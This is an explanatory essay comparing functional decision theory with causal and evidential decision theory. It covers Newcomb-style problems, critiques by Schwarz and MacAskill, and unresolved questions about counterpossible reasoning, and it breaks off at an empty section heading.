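# Does Artificial General Intelligence Need a New Decision Theory? The Dispute Between MIRI and Academic Philosophers

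## What is functional decision theory, and which theories is it meant to replace?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Philosophers have long argued over two theories. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act she would be most pleased to learn she had taken. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that both are mistaken and proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a replacement. Under FDT, an agent treats her choice as the output of a decision function and chooses the output with the best expected results, taking into account everywhere that someone computes or predicts that function. Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley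 nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI.

Few academic philosophers have answered them in public, but two did so in detail. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) is an edited version of his referee report on the paper for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. Will MacAskill then posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) on LessWrong, the online forum where many of the ideas behind FDT had first appeared. Both held that FDT gives absurd advice in some cases and has not been properly defined. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) did set out the theory in a peer-reviewed journal, the Journal of Philosophy, but in July 2026 *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* still described the debate as at an impasse.

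### Expected utility, and two ways to compute it

The rival theories agree that a rational agent takes the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The method fails if the probabilities don't vary with the act. Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a student who decides not to study because, whether she passes her exam or fails it, she would have more fun by not studying. She ignores that studying raises her chance of passing from 20 percent to 90. If she values studying and passing at 1, studying and failing at −8, passing without study at 5 and failing without study at −2, then studying scores 0.1 on average and not studying scores −0.6.

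CDT and EDT disagree about whether an agent should count outcomes that her act is evidence for but does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and causation with a coin of unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. An EDT agent weights outcomes by how likely they are *given* that she acts, so she counts everything her act is evidence for, while a CDT agent counts only what her act would bring about. In most situations this makes no difference, because acts are usually evidence for good outcomes by causing them.

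The two theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. The predictor has since gone away.

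An EDT agent reasons from what her choice would indicate:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So she takes one box. (The paper misprints the first of these sums as $999,000.) A CDT agent starts from the fact that nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. Let p be her probability that it is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 to her, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. The predictor is likely to have foreseen this, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

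The causal side has a good reply to this apparent refutation of CDT, and Schwarz's textbook puts it well. In the textbook's version, a friend who has seen inside the opaque box wants you to do as well as possible. Whether the box is empty or full, she will advise you to take both. You already know what this fully informed adviser would say, so you have reason to take both boxes without hearing from her.

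### The smoking lesion

For an agent who wants to end up with the million, EDT looks like the better theory so far. Yudkowsky and Soares reject it too, and they introduce their reasons with a problem from Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and, 99 percent of the time, gives them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1 percent of the time. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

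The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. If the agent treats smoking as a sure sign of the lesion, the expected value under EDT is $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so an EDT agent refrains. A CDT agent smokes. Refraining seems wrong because it does not remove the lesion and only spares her the evidence that she has it, which the philosopher David Lewis called managing the news.

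Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Ellery Eells. The lesion makes people more likely to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke. An agent who can feel that desire, the tickle, already has the evidence about the lesion that smoking would have given her, so she smokes even if she follows EDT. A drawback of this defence is that it yields a version of EDT that two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

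Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the case is contrived, because it needs an agent who does not know her own desires. They also point out that nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so the correlation she fears would not exist. In their view, she is faulted for acting on a false belief that the problem requires her to hold. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

The case against EDT therefore needs another argument, and the best candidate in the paper is XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the rumour is false and she will pay, or it is true and she will not. Once the letter arrives, paying is proof that the house is sound and refusing is proof of termites, so an EDT agent pays, even though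 paying does nothing to the termites. CDT and FDT agents both refuse. The tickle defence does not help here, because an EDT agent pays even with perfect knowledge of her own mind.

Schwarz objects that FDT's proponents wrongly treat the failure of both standard theories, CDT and EDT, as common ground. He knows of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he would call problematic, and he suspects that Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, would say the same of EDT.

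### Why a predictor differs from a lesion

Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a consistent agent must either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain. In both problems, a process she cannot affect settles whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares instead want an agent who one-boxes *and* smokes.

To show that the combination makes sense, they borrow a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's earlier work in which a CDT agent is offered two binding contracts in advance. One commits her to one-boxing and takes effect before the predictor makes the forecast. The other commits her to not smoking and takes effect before any cancer spreads. She will sign the first, because it causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, and reject the second, because it does nothing for her health. So even by CDT's own standards, the two problems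 differ in a way that matters to a decision.

The paper explains the difference with two well-functioning calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, though neither influences the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function.

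Causal dependence is a special case of this. A scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. Coincidence does not qualify. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. On this account, a shared history isn't essential either. Calculators on Earth have common ancestors, but a human calculator's results would match just as well those of one built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves.

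A good predictor is like the second calculator. She has a model of the agent, in her head, on paper or in a computer, and bases her forecast on what the model does. To the extent that the model is accurate, the forecast and the act agree for the same reason that the two displays agree. A lesion does not model anybody, so its correlation with smoking is, in FDT's terms, merely statistical.

The clearest case is a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. The twins sit in separate rooms and reason in exactly the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because her choice cannot affect her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more either way. An FDT agent treats her choice as determining the result of the reasoning in both rooms, so she cooperates to get $1,000,000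 rather than $1,000.

### The three formulas

In each theory, the agent has a model of the world. For each act she could take, she imagines a change to the model, and she picks the act whose imagined world has the highest expected utility. The theories differ in what she changes. Below, E(V ∣ …) is the expected utility under the supposition after the bar, x is what the agent has observed, and a is the act she is considering.

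| Theory | The agent picks the a that maximises | What she does to her model |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(V ∣ Obs = x, Act = a) | Conditions on the act, as if learning that she had taken it |
| CDT | E(V ∣ do(Act = a), Obs = x) | Intervenes on the act and updates only its effects |
| FDT | E(V ∣ do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) | Intervenes on the output of her decision function and updates everything that depends on it |

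The *do* operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets a variable to a chosen value, recomputes the variables that depend on it, and leaves the rest unchanged. P stands for the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph whose arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. CDT uses causal arrows, but FDT's graph must also record logical dependence, such as the link between a function and everyone who computes it.

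MacAskill contrasts the theories by which correlations each one counts beyond those due to the act's own effects. CDT counts none, EDT counts all, and FDT counts only those that hold because something elsewhere depends on the agent's algorithm.

Fiona, the paper's model FDT agent, approaches Newcomb's problem with a picture of the world that contains the boxes, the predictor, her own body and, as a separate item, the output of her decision function. She first supposes that the output is "one box" and works out what follows, keeping her beliefs about anything that does not depend on the function. Her body takes one box, and because the predictor modelled the same function, that box is 99 percent likely to be full. The expected value is $990,000. She then supposes that the output is "two boxes", which gives an expected value of $11,000, so she takes one box.

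An EDT agent calculates the same two figures differently, and the smoking lesion problem shows how much the method matters. Fiona's graph for that problem has an arrow from her decision function to her smoking but none to the cancer. Changing the function's output doesn't change her risk, so she smokes. In the paper's formal version, the lesion determines which of two sets of desires she has, and she cannot tell which. Smoking then beats refraining by $1,000 times her probability of having the lesion.

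Fiona knows that she follows FDT, so she is nearly certain that she will one-box and therefore that the opaque box is full. An obvious worry is that she should then take both boxes. "Functional Decision Theory" answers that she does not evaluate an act by holding her present beliefs fixed. To imagine herself two-boxing, she has to imagine her function giving a different output, and in that world the opaque box is probably empty. She does not believe that her choice sends a signal into the past, but she does have to suppose something impossible, since a fixed function gives only one output for a given input, just as 6288 + 1048 can only equal 7336.

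### Choosing after the facts are in

In each case so far, FDT agrees with one of the older theories, but it differs from both in Parfit's Hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. Being left behind would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000.

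Suppose she has reached the city. A CDT agent does not pay, because she is already safe and paying gains her nothing. An EDT agent does not pay either, because given that she is already in the city, paying only indicates that she will be $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this from the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. An FDT agent pays, because she reasons that if her decision function produced a refusal, the driver would have predicted it and left her in the desert.

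Many people share the intuition that paying is right, but they are less happy with FDT's answer to Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large one if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the small one on seeing both full. Suppose the agent sees that both are full. Under both CDT and EDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only the large one is worth $1,000,000, so the agent takes both. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that taking both is the common view. Under FDT, the agent takes only the large box and leaves the $1,000.

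The reason is visible in the formulas. In EDT and CDT the observation x stands after the bar, so the agent discards every possibility that conflicts with what she sees. In FDT it has moved inside the brackets. What Fiona sees tells her which of her function's outputs she is choosing, in this case the output for the input "full box", and she still weighs the worlds in which the box is empty. Assume that she would take both boxes if she found the large one empty. Then the sums are:

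- One-box on seeing it full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
- Two-box on seeing it full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An agent would use these figures if she were choosing a rule for herself before the predictor had looked at her. FDT is designed this way so that an agent acts as she would have precommitted to act, even if she never made the commitment.

They offer several arguments for accepting the odd result. The first is that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker. In both, someone confers a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if she expects the agent to give up $1,000 afterwards. People who would pay the driver but take both boxes may be responding to how vivid the cash is, or to a moral debt to someone who saved their life. The second argument is that CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to one-boxing if they had advance warning.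 They think that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is rational to behave as though one had. Finally, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, because seeing into the box will lead her to take both. They claim that FDT agents never expect to lose by learning something.

A causal theorist can reply to the precommitment argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though the act of one-boxing remains irrational. Some causal theorists openly accept that the best plan and the best act may diverge over time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for a method of choosing that, by its own standards, an agent should keep using. Much of the dispute comes back to this disagreement, which calculation cannot settle because both sides agree on the arithmetic.

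### Forerunners, and what the name covers

The 2017 paper lists earlier work on similar ideas by David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham, Wolfgang Spohn and Drescher, along with Yudkowsky's own "timeless decision theory" of 2010 and a theory by Wei Dai. In the draft he refereed, Schwarz found no mention of Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* or Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", both of which he thought very close to FDT.

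The theory most similar to functional decision theory is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and a string of data representing its memories and senses, and to consider which output to choose. UDT's answer is to follow the policy that looked best before you made any observations, where a policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. In the compact version given in McAllister's (2011) *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the algorithm works out the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before it receives any input. It keeps the best mapping and, when an input arrives, returns the output that mapping assigns to it.

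Under the 2017 formula, FDT chooses one act at a time, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses whole policies, and that they simplified it to make it easier to explain. With that change, the two theories are hard to tell apart. They still differ in how the agent supposes that her algorithm gives some other output. Soares recalls in Bensinger (2021), *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, that Dai did not endorse the paper's use of causal-style graphs for this, and that this was one reason Dai declined to be a co-author.

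In the same exchange, MIRI staff use "FDT" more loosely than the paper does. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, describes it as an umbrella term for UDT-like approaches. His colleague Scott Garrabrant sorts decision theories by three questions: whether the agent identifies with her algorithm or her physical body, whether she evaluates options by intervening or by conditioning, and whether she sets her observations aside when she does so. Garrabrant thinks FDT mainly answers the question about the algorithm. Bensinger thinks the FDT of the paper was also meant to require setting observations aside, while leaving open the choice between intervening and conditioning. Abram Demski, also of MIRI, thinks an FDT agent might or might not set her observations aside. Replying to MacAskill in 2019, Demski said that the vagueness was partly by design, and that UDT was the more concrete theory to argue about.

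## Do agents who follow functional decision theory really do better?

The main argument for FDT is that its followers end up better off, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as the most important test. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, they say that defenders of all three theories would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They think it would then be strange if some other theory were the correct account of rationality.

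Arguments of this form are older than FDT. Philosophers call one of them the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection to CDT, and the philosophical dialogue *Newcomb University* cites a 1981 work by David Lewis for it. Preston Greene's "success-first" approach is an academic version of the argument. According to a review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem*, Greene's approach recommends one-boxing even with transparent boxes when applied to dispositions to choose.

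Causal theorists usually defend two-boxing by dominance, because both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever the opaque box holds. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this argument assumes CDT's way of imagining alternatives, which holds the prediction fixed while the act changes. If one instead holds fixed the link between prediction and act, switching to two boxes makes the agent poorer. Since each theory has its own version of dominance, Yudkowsky and Soares propose comparing the theories by how well agents who follow them do.

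### Which problems count

No decision theory gets the best results in every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards only people who always choose the act that comes first in the alphabet, in which case that rule would beat every rival. They therefore limit their claim for FDT to "fair problems", in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They know of no such problem in which FDT loses to a rival. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor cares only whether the agent will take one box, not how she decides.

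They admit in a footnote that they cannot define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, the FDT agent in their examples, and punishes any agent who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game and a CDT agent might win it, even though the rule depends only on what each agent does. Intuitively, for a fair comparison, the CDT agent should play against a copy of himself. But they know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the equivalent problem for another.

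Schwarz also sees a problem with the word "depends". If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often get better results than FDT. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends partly on the opaque box's contents, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading that favours FDT in many cases, but he thinks it is tailored to the theory.

### Mechanical blackmail

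Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate FDT's advantage with a blackmailer who holds information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish the information unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent then receives a letter saying that the program is running.

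CDT and EDT agents both pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000, and this makes them safe to blackmail. An FDT agent compares what happens to payers with what happens to refusers. Payers always get the letter and lose $1,000, while refusers get it only when the blackmailer wrongly expects them to pay. If she makes that mistake with probability e, refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, which is less than $1,000 whenever e is below 0.1 percent.

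At an error rate of 0.09 percent, refusing costs $900 and the FDT agent refuses, even after receiving the letter. The paper adds that she would pay at an error rate of 0.011 percent. That must be a mistake for 0.11 percent, because refusing would cost $110 at the printed rate and $1,100 at the corrected one.

Schwarz considers a similar case in which the blackmailer wants only $1 and the agent will never face such a situation again, so refusing would deter nobody. He thinks she would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse seldom receive such threats, but Schwarz objects that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table", since she has already been threatened.

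Some readers replied that an FDT agent could never be in this position. That is true only if the blackmailer is infallible, and Schwarz's blackmailer is very reliable but can err. Another reader pointed out that an FDT agent does pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. By the formula above, with $1,000,000 at stake, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the error rate is below one in a million. Schwarz answered that he needs only one case in which the blackmailer is reliable enough for an FDT agent to refuse.

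He agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he would rather judge a theory by how well it does in a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them. By that measure, CDT does better in the letter case, because a CDT agent who has the letter loses $1 while an FDT agent who has it is ruined. He concedes that he cannot prove his measure is better.

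But CDT does not always come out ahead, even when agents start from the same position. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Death in Damascus, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He predicts perfectly, so he will be wherever she goes. Fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. An FDT agent stays and saves the $1,000. A CDT agent who expects to stay has a reason to flee, and once she expects to flee, she has a reason to stay. Under a procedure proposed by the causal theorist James Joyce, she stays with a probability of 50.05 percent and otherwise flees, so she wastes the $1,000 about half the time. She would also refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that gave her an even chance of escape, because she calculates that she already has about that chance.

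Schwarz says that most causal theorists would not accept that CDT goes wrong in cases like this. An EDT agent would also stay, and would buy the coin, so if the example succeeds, it counts against CDT without favouring FDT over EDT.

### Procreation and Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz also offers cases in which he thinks FDT agents do worse. In one, Procreation, someone is deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a good chance that she would not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that she have a child. A CDT agent with the same father has no child and a much better life. The FDT agent does worse because, when she considers a different choice, she imagines FDT recommending it to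 everyone who uses the theory, including her father.

One reader objected that the two agents face different problems, because the FDT agent shares her father's theory and the CDT agent does not. If each agent's father had followed the same theory as his daughter, the CDT agent would probably never have been born. This is a reasonable defence of FDT's record, but it requires the translation between problems that Yudkowsky and Soares could not supply for the game with Fiona's copy. Other readers doubted that the father could have faced the same choice, since his existence would then have depended on his own father's use of FDT, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz replied that the agent needs only some reason to believe that her father faced it.

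Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* later added a simpler case, Newcomb's Revenge. The agent again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, but a demon has tried to find out what she would do in the *original* Newcomb's problem. It has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it concluded that she would take both boxes there, and nothing if it concluded that she would take one. In Revenge, everyone should take both boxes, and FDT agents do. If the demon is right about them, people committed to one-boxing in the original problem leave with $1,000, while those committed to two-boxing leave with $1,001,000.

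Yudkowsky and Soares had already set such cases aside as unfair in 2017, because they punish an agent for her behaviour in a different problem. One of their examples was a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she expects to two-box in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz sees no difference in fairness, since the original demon rewards people for being disposed to one-box just as the demon in Revenge rewards them for being disposed to two-box.

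In the original problem, the demon predicts the choice the agent is now making, whereas in Revenge it has predicted a choice she may never face. This difference is decisive for an FDT agent, but a CDT agent points out that in both cases the million is already either in the box or not. The two sides therefore can't use the idea of a fair problem as a neutral test. Still, Revenge shows that FDT's success depends on which predictors an agent is likely to meet.

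Yudkowsky and Soares think problems like Newcomb's are common. They imagine an agent who can spend $1,000 to vote and will receive $1,000,000 if and only if she and nine others all vote. Ten FDT agents vote because each sees that the others are reasoning the same way, while ten CDT agents stay home unless they already expect the others to vote.

A reader of Schwarz's post similarly argued, without offering data, that people often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, and that they rarely behave like the demon in Revenge. Schwarz replied, also without data, that such situations may resemble Newcomb's problem only if we make simplistic assumptions about what people want. Real people also care about each other, their integrity and their reputation, which can give even a CDT agent reason to cooperate.

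### Bomb

MacAskill's case against FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* begins with a problem he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left because the simulation took Right. It would have put no bomb there if the simulation had taken Left. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note explaining all this. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict her again.

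According to CDT and EDT, she should take Right. Under FDT, as MacAskill understands it, she should take Left, because if her algorithm produced "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too, there would be no bomb and she would save $100. He thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his name for a principle that he thinks any decision theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what the world is like and what each act will bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. One might object that nobody should be completely certain of such things, but he replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would serve as well.

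The choice looks different when evaluated before the prediction. An agent whose policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb will almost certainly pay $100. An agent whose policy is to take Left will almost certainly pay nothing, but has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. If she would pay D dollars to avoid that death, the Left policy costs her an average of D ÷ 10²⁴ dollars, so it is better as long as D is less than 10²⁶. Yudkowsky and Soares usually value survival at $1,000,000, which makes the average cost a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. An agent who would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid burning takes Right even under FDT.

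In his comments on MacAskill's post, Abram Demski argued that the earlier point of view is correct. He thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do under that arrangement. Bomb specifies the predictor's error rate, and therefore how unlikely the agent's situation is. Demski compares the agent to a gambler who has lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, a loss that does not show she bet badly.

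MacAskill had seen a version of this reply before publishing and thought it proved too much. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and preferred hummus. If her choice is judged by her earlier beliefs, he said, she should still choose avocado. Demski answers convincingly that the policy that looked best beforehand was to eat whichever she turned out to like, which now means hummus, so judging policies by the prior odds does not mean ignoring what one learns.

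The comparison with the gambler is weaker because the gambler has nothing left to decide after the dice are rolled, while the agent in Bomb still has to choose a box. Given the odds, taking Left was the better policy, but the two sides disagree about whether she should still follow it when she can see the bomb.

Another commenter on MacAskill's post, writing about UDT, noticed that Bomb does not specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left. A real agent who sees a bomb can then infer that the predictor made a mistake, and under UDT too she should take Right.

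If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she cares only about herself, she might reason that she should take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real, and her choice doesn't matter if she is the simulation, which will end as soon as she chooses. UDT cannot reproduce this reasoning because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". In effect, it makes her care about her copies. The commenter thought this was a real problem for applying UDT to humans, who plausibly do have such selfish values, but not for designing an AI. Someone else replied that even a selfish person would want to commit herself to Left before opening her eyes, but agreed that taking Right would be rational if she hadn't.

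### Judging acts and judging agents

MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have confused a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is the standard an act must meet to be right, while a decision procedure is the method an agent should use to choose. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will do worse than one who follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be recommending a procedure when they point to how well FDT *agents* do. MacAskill therefore finds it odd that they present the three theories as rivals.

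He also doubts that FDT is the best decision procedure. The procedure a parent should want her daughter to follow depends on the world the daughter will live in, and it would not be FDT if people there burned FDT agents at the stake. Nobody can perform the calculations of any of these theories at every moment anyway, so the best procedure for a human would consist mostly of rough rules.

MacAskill prefers what he calls global CDT, which judges everything by its expected effects, including acts, rules and kinds of character. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperative person is the right kind of person to be, for instance because others can recognise her and choose to deal with her. Demski replied that these distinctions do not remove FDT's main appeal. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should choose the best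 acts. Under global CDT these can conflict, and MacAskill accepts that a rational disposition sometimes produces an irrational act.

The July 2026 proposal to recast FDT as "commitment theory" also gives up the claim that such acts are rational. Under this proposal, an agent should make one general commitment now, to always act as it would have been good to commit herself to acting. From then on, she does what FDT recommends, out of something like loyalty to her past self. She pays the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker and refuses the blackmailer. She would also have to take Left in Bomb, and the proposal leaves open whether a person could go through with that.

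Schwarz agrees that an agent who knows she will face Newcomb's problem should bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction if she can. Her later self would then carry out the plan without making a decision. But he sees no general reason to commit without such a warning, because the same commitment would cost her $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. This is also a good objection to the 2026 proposal, which treats the general commitment as good by definition. Whether the commitment pays depends on whether she will meet more predictors who reward it or more who punish it.

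That is a factual question, and so are how accurate real predictors are and whether real people can keep such a commitment. Answering these questions would not end the dispute, because MacAskill and Demski can agree on every fact in Bomb, including that people with the Left policy almost always do better and that this agent will burn if she follows it, and still disagree about what "rational" should mean. MacAskill calls taking Left irrational because it will burn her, while Demski calls it optimal because it belongs to the policy with the best prospects. Comparing winnings cannot settle this while they disagree about which winnings to compare.

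### What philosophers choose

The latest survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, dates from 2020. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 1,071 of the 1,785 respondents gave a view on Newcomb's problem, and the rest skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Of those who answered, 39 percent favoured taking two boxes and 31 percent one. The margin was much wider among the 48 decision theorists who answered, with 73 percent for two boxes and 21 percent for one.

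Most specialists in the survey therefore reject FDT's answer to the original problem. FDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing there, so the question does not distinguish between them. They disagree about the transparent version, which Schwarz tried on an undergraduate class. Few of the one-boxers were evidential theorists, and after some discussion many of them agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when they could see the money in both.

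## Is functional decision theory defined well enough to apply?

To weigh her options, an FDT agent has to work out what would happen if her decision function gave an output other than the one it must give. Philosophers call such an impossible supposition a counterpossible. A supposition like "if I had missed the train" is easier to reason about, because missing the train was possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of reasoning from counterpossibles, and they call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They wanted an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and revises the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it is true. They did not know how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has a graph of everything that depends on her decision function. Given this graph, her calculation is as exact as a CDT agent's, but she has no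 method for drawing the graph. Judea Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In their examples, they draw the arrow from the agent's decision function to the predictor's forecast themselves.

Even so, they consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that supposition is contradictory if the conjecture is true. An FDT agent also only needs to answer a narrow range of questions, such as how a forecast would change if her function gave a different output. People seem to cope with such questions when they notice that someone is predicting them.

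This is some evidence that workable methods exist. But a method for handling a mathematician's uncertainty might not help an FDT agent such as Fiona. The mathematician can work on the conjecture without knowing whether it is true, whereas Fiona is nearly certain what her function returns and has to suppose that it returns something else.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing impossible propositions. Mathematicians suppose them in proofs by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, for example, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. But they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. An FDT agent who reasoned this way would conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars, so she could not rank any act above another.

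She could refuse to draw some of these conclusions, but then her probabilities would be incoherent. While she supposes that her function returns "two boxes", she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the function returns "one box". She would therefore be certain of some premises while rejecting a consequence of them, which violates the laws of probability.

It is also unclear whether an agent who imagines FDT giving different advice in one problem may assume that its advice in unrelated problems stays the same. If she may not, Schwarz points out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

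His remaining objection concerns a representation theorem. Such a theorem proves that anyone whose preferences meet certain constraints chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. One constraint, for example, is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Decision theorists can therefore argue for expected utility without relying on intuitions about particular cases. James Joyce proved a version general enough to cover both CDT and EDT, which differ in how the agent supposes that she performs an act. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it also covers FDT, because FDT is just another way of supposing.

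Schwarz doubts this because FDT seems to violate the first two conditions in Joyce's statement of the representation theorem. The agent's probabilities must stay coherent under the supposition, and the act she supposes must come out true. When an FDT agent holding a blackmail letter supposes that her function returns "refuse", she imagines a world in which she probably got no letter and so refused nothing. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, but it does limited damage to FDT, since Schwarz himself regards a representation theorem as optional.

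### A possible repair

Schwarz also suggests how FDT might avoid counterpossibles. The agent could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given act in the present problem. Such agents could exist even if she is not one of them, so she is not supposing anything impossible. He does not see why Yudkowsky and Soares require her to hold fixed that she follows FDT.

Alexander Kocurek, who supports CDT, develops the idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024). "My decision algorithm" can refer to the function an agent actually runs, or to whichever function she runs in the situation she is imagining. On the second reading, a different output is possible because she could have run a different function. Kocurek argues that, on this reading, an agent following FDT still one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, smokes in the smoking lesion problem and stays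 in Damascus. Counterpossibles arise only for an agent who knows which function she runs and remains certain of it whatever she supposes. Few humans are in that position, but an AI with access to its own source code might be.

Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function. They objected that the predictor forecasts the output of the function she actually uses, so changing her function would not change the forecast. But if the predictor had examined *her*, it would have found a different function if she had been running one, and the forecast would have changed for ordinary causal reasons.

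Their objection is stronger when the agent faces an independent copy. If the agent had been the kind of person who cooperates, it does not follow that someone on the other side of the universe who happens to reason like her would have cooperated too. The repair seems to work for predictors who study the agent, but it may not justify cooperation between unconnected copies, which FDT was also meant to justify.

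### When do two systems run the same algorithm?

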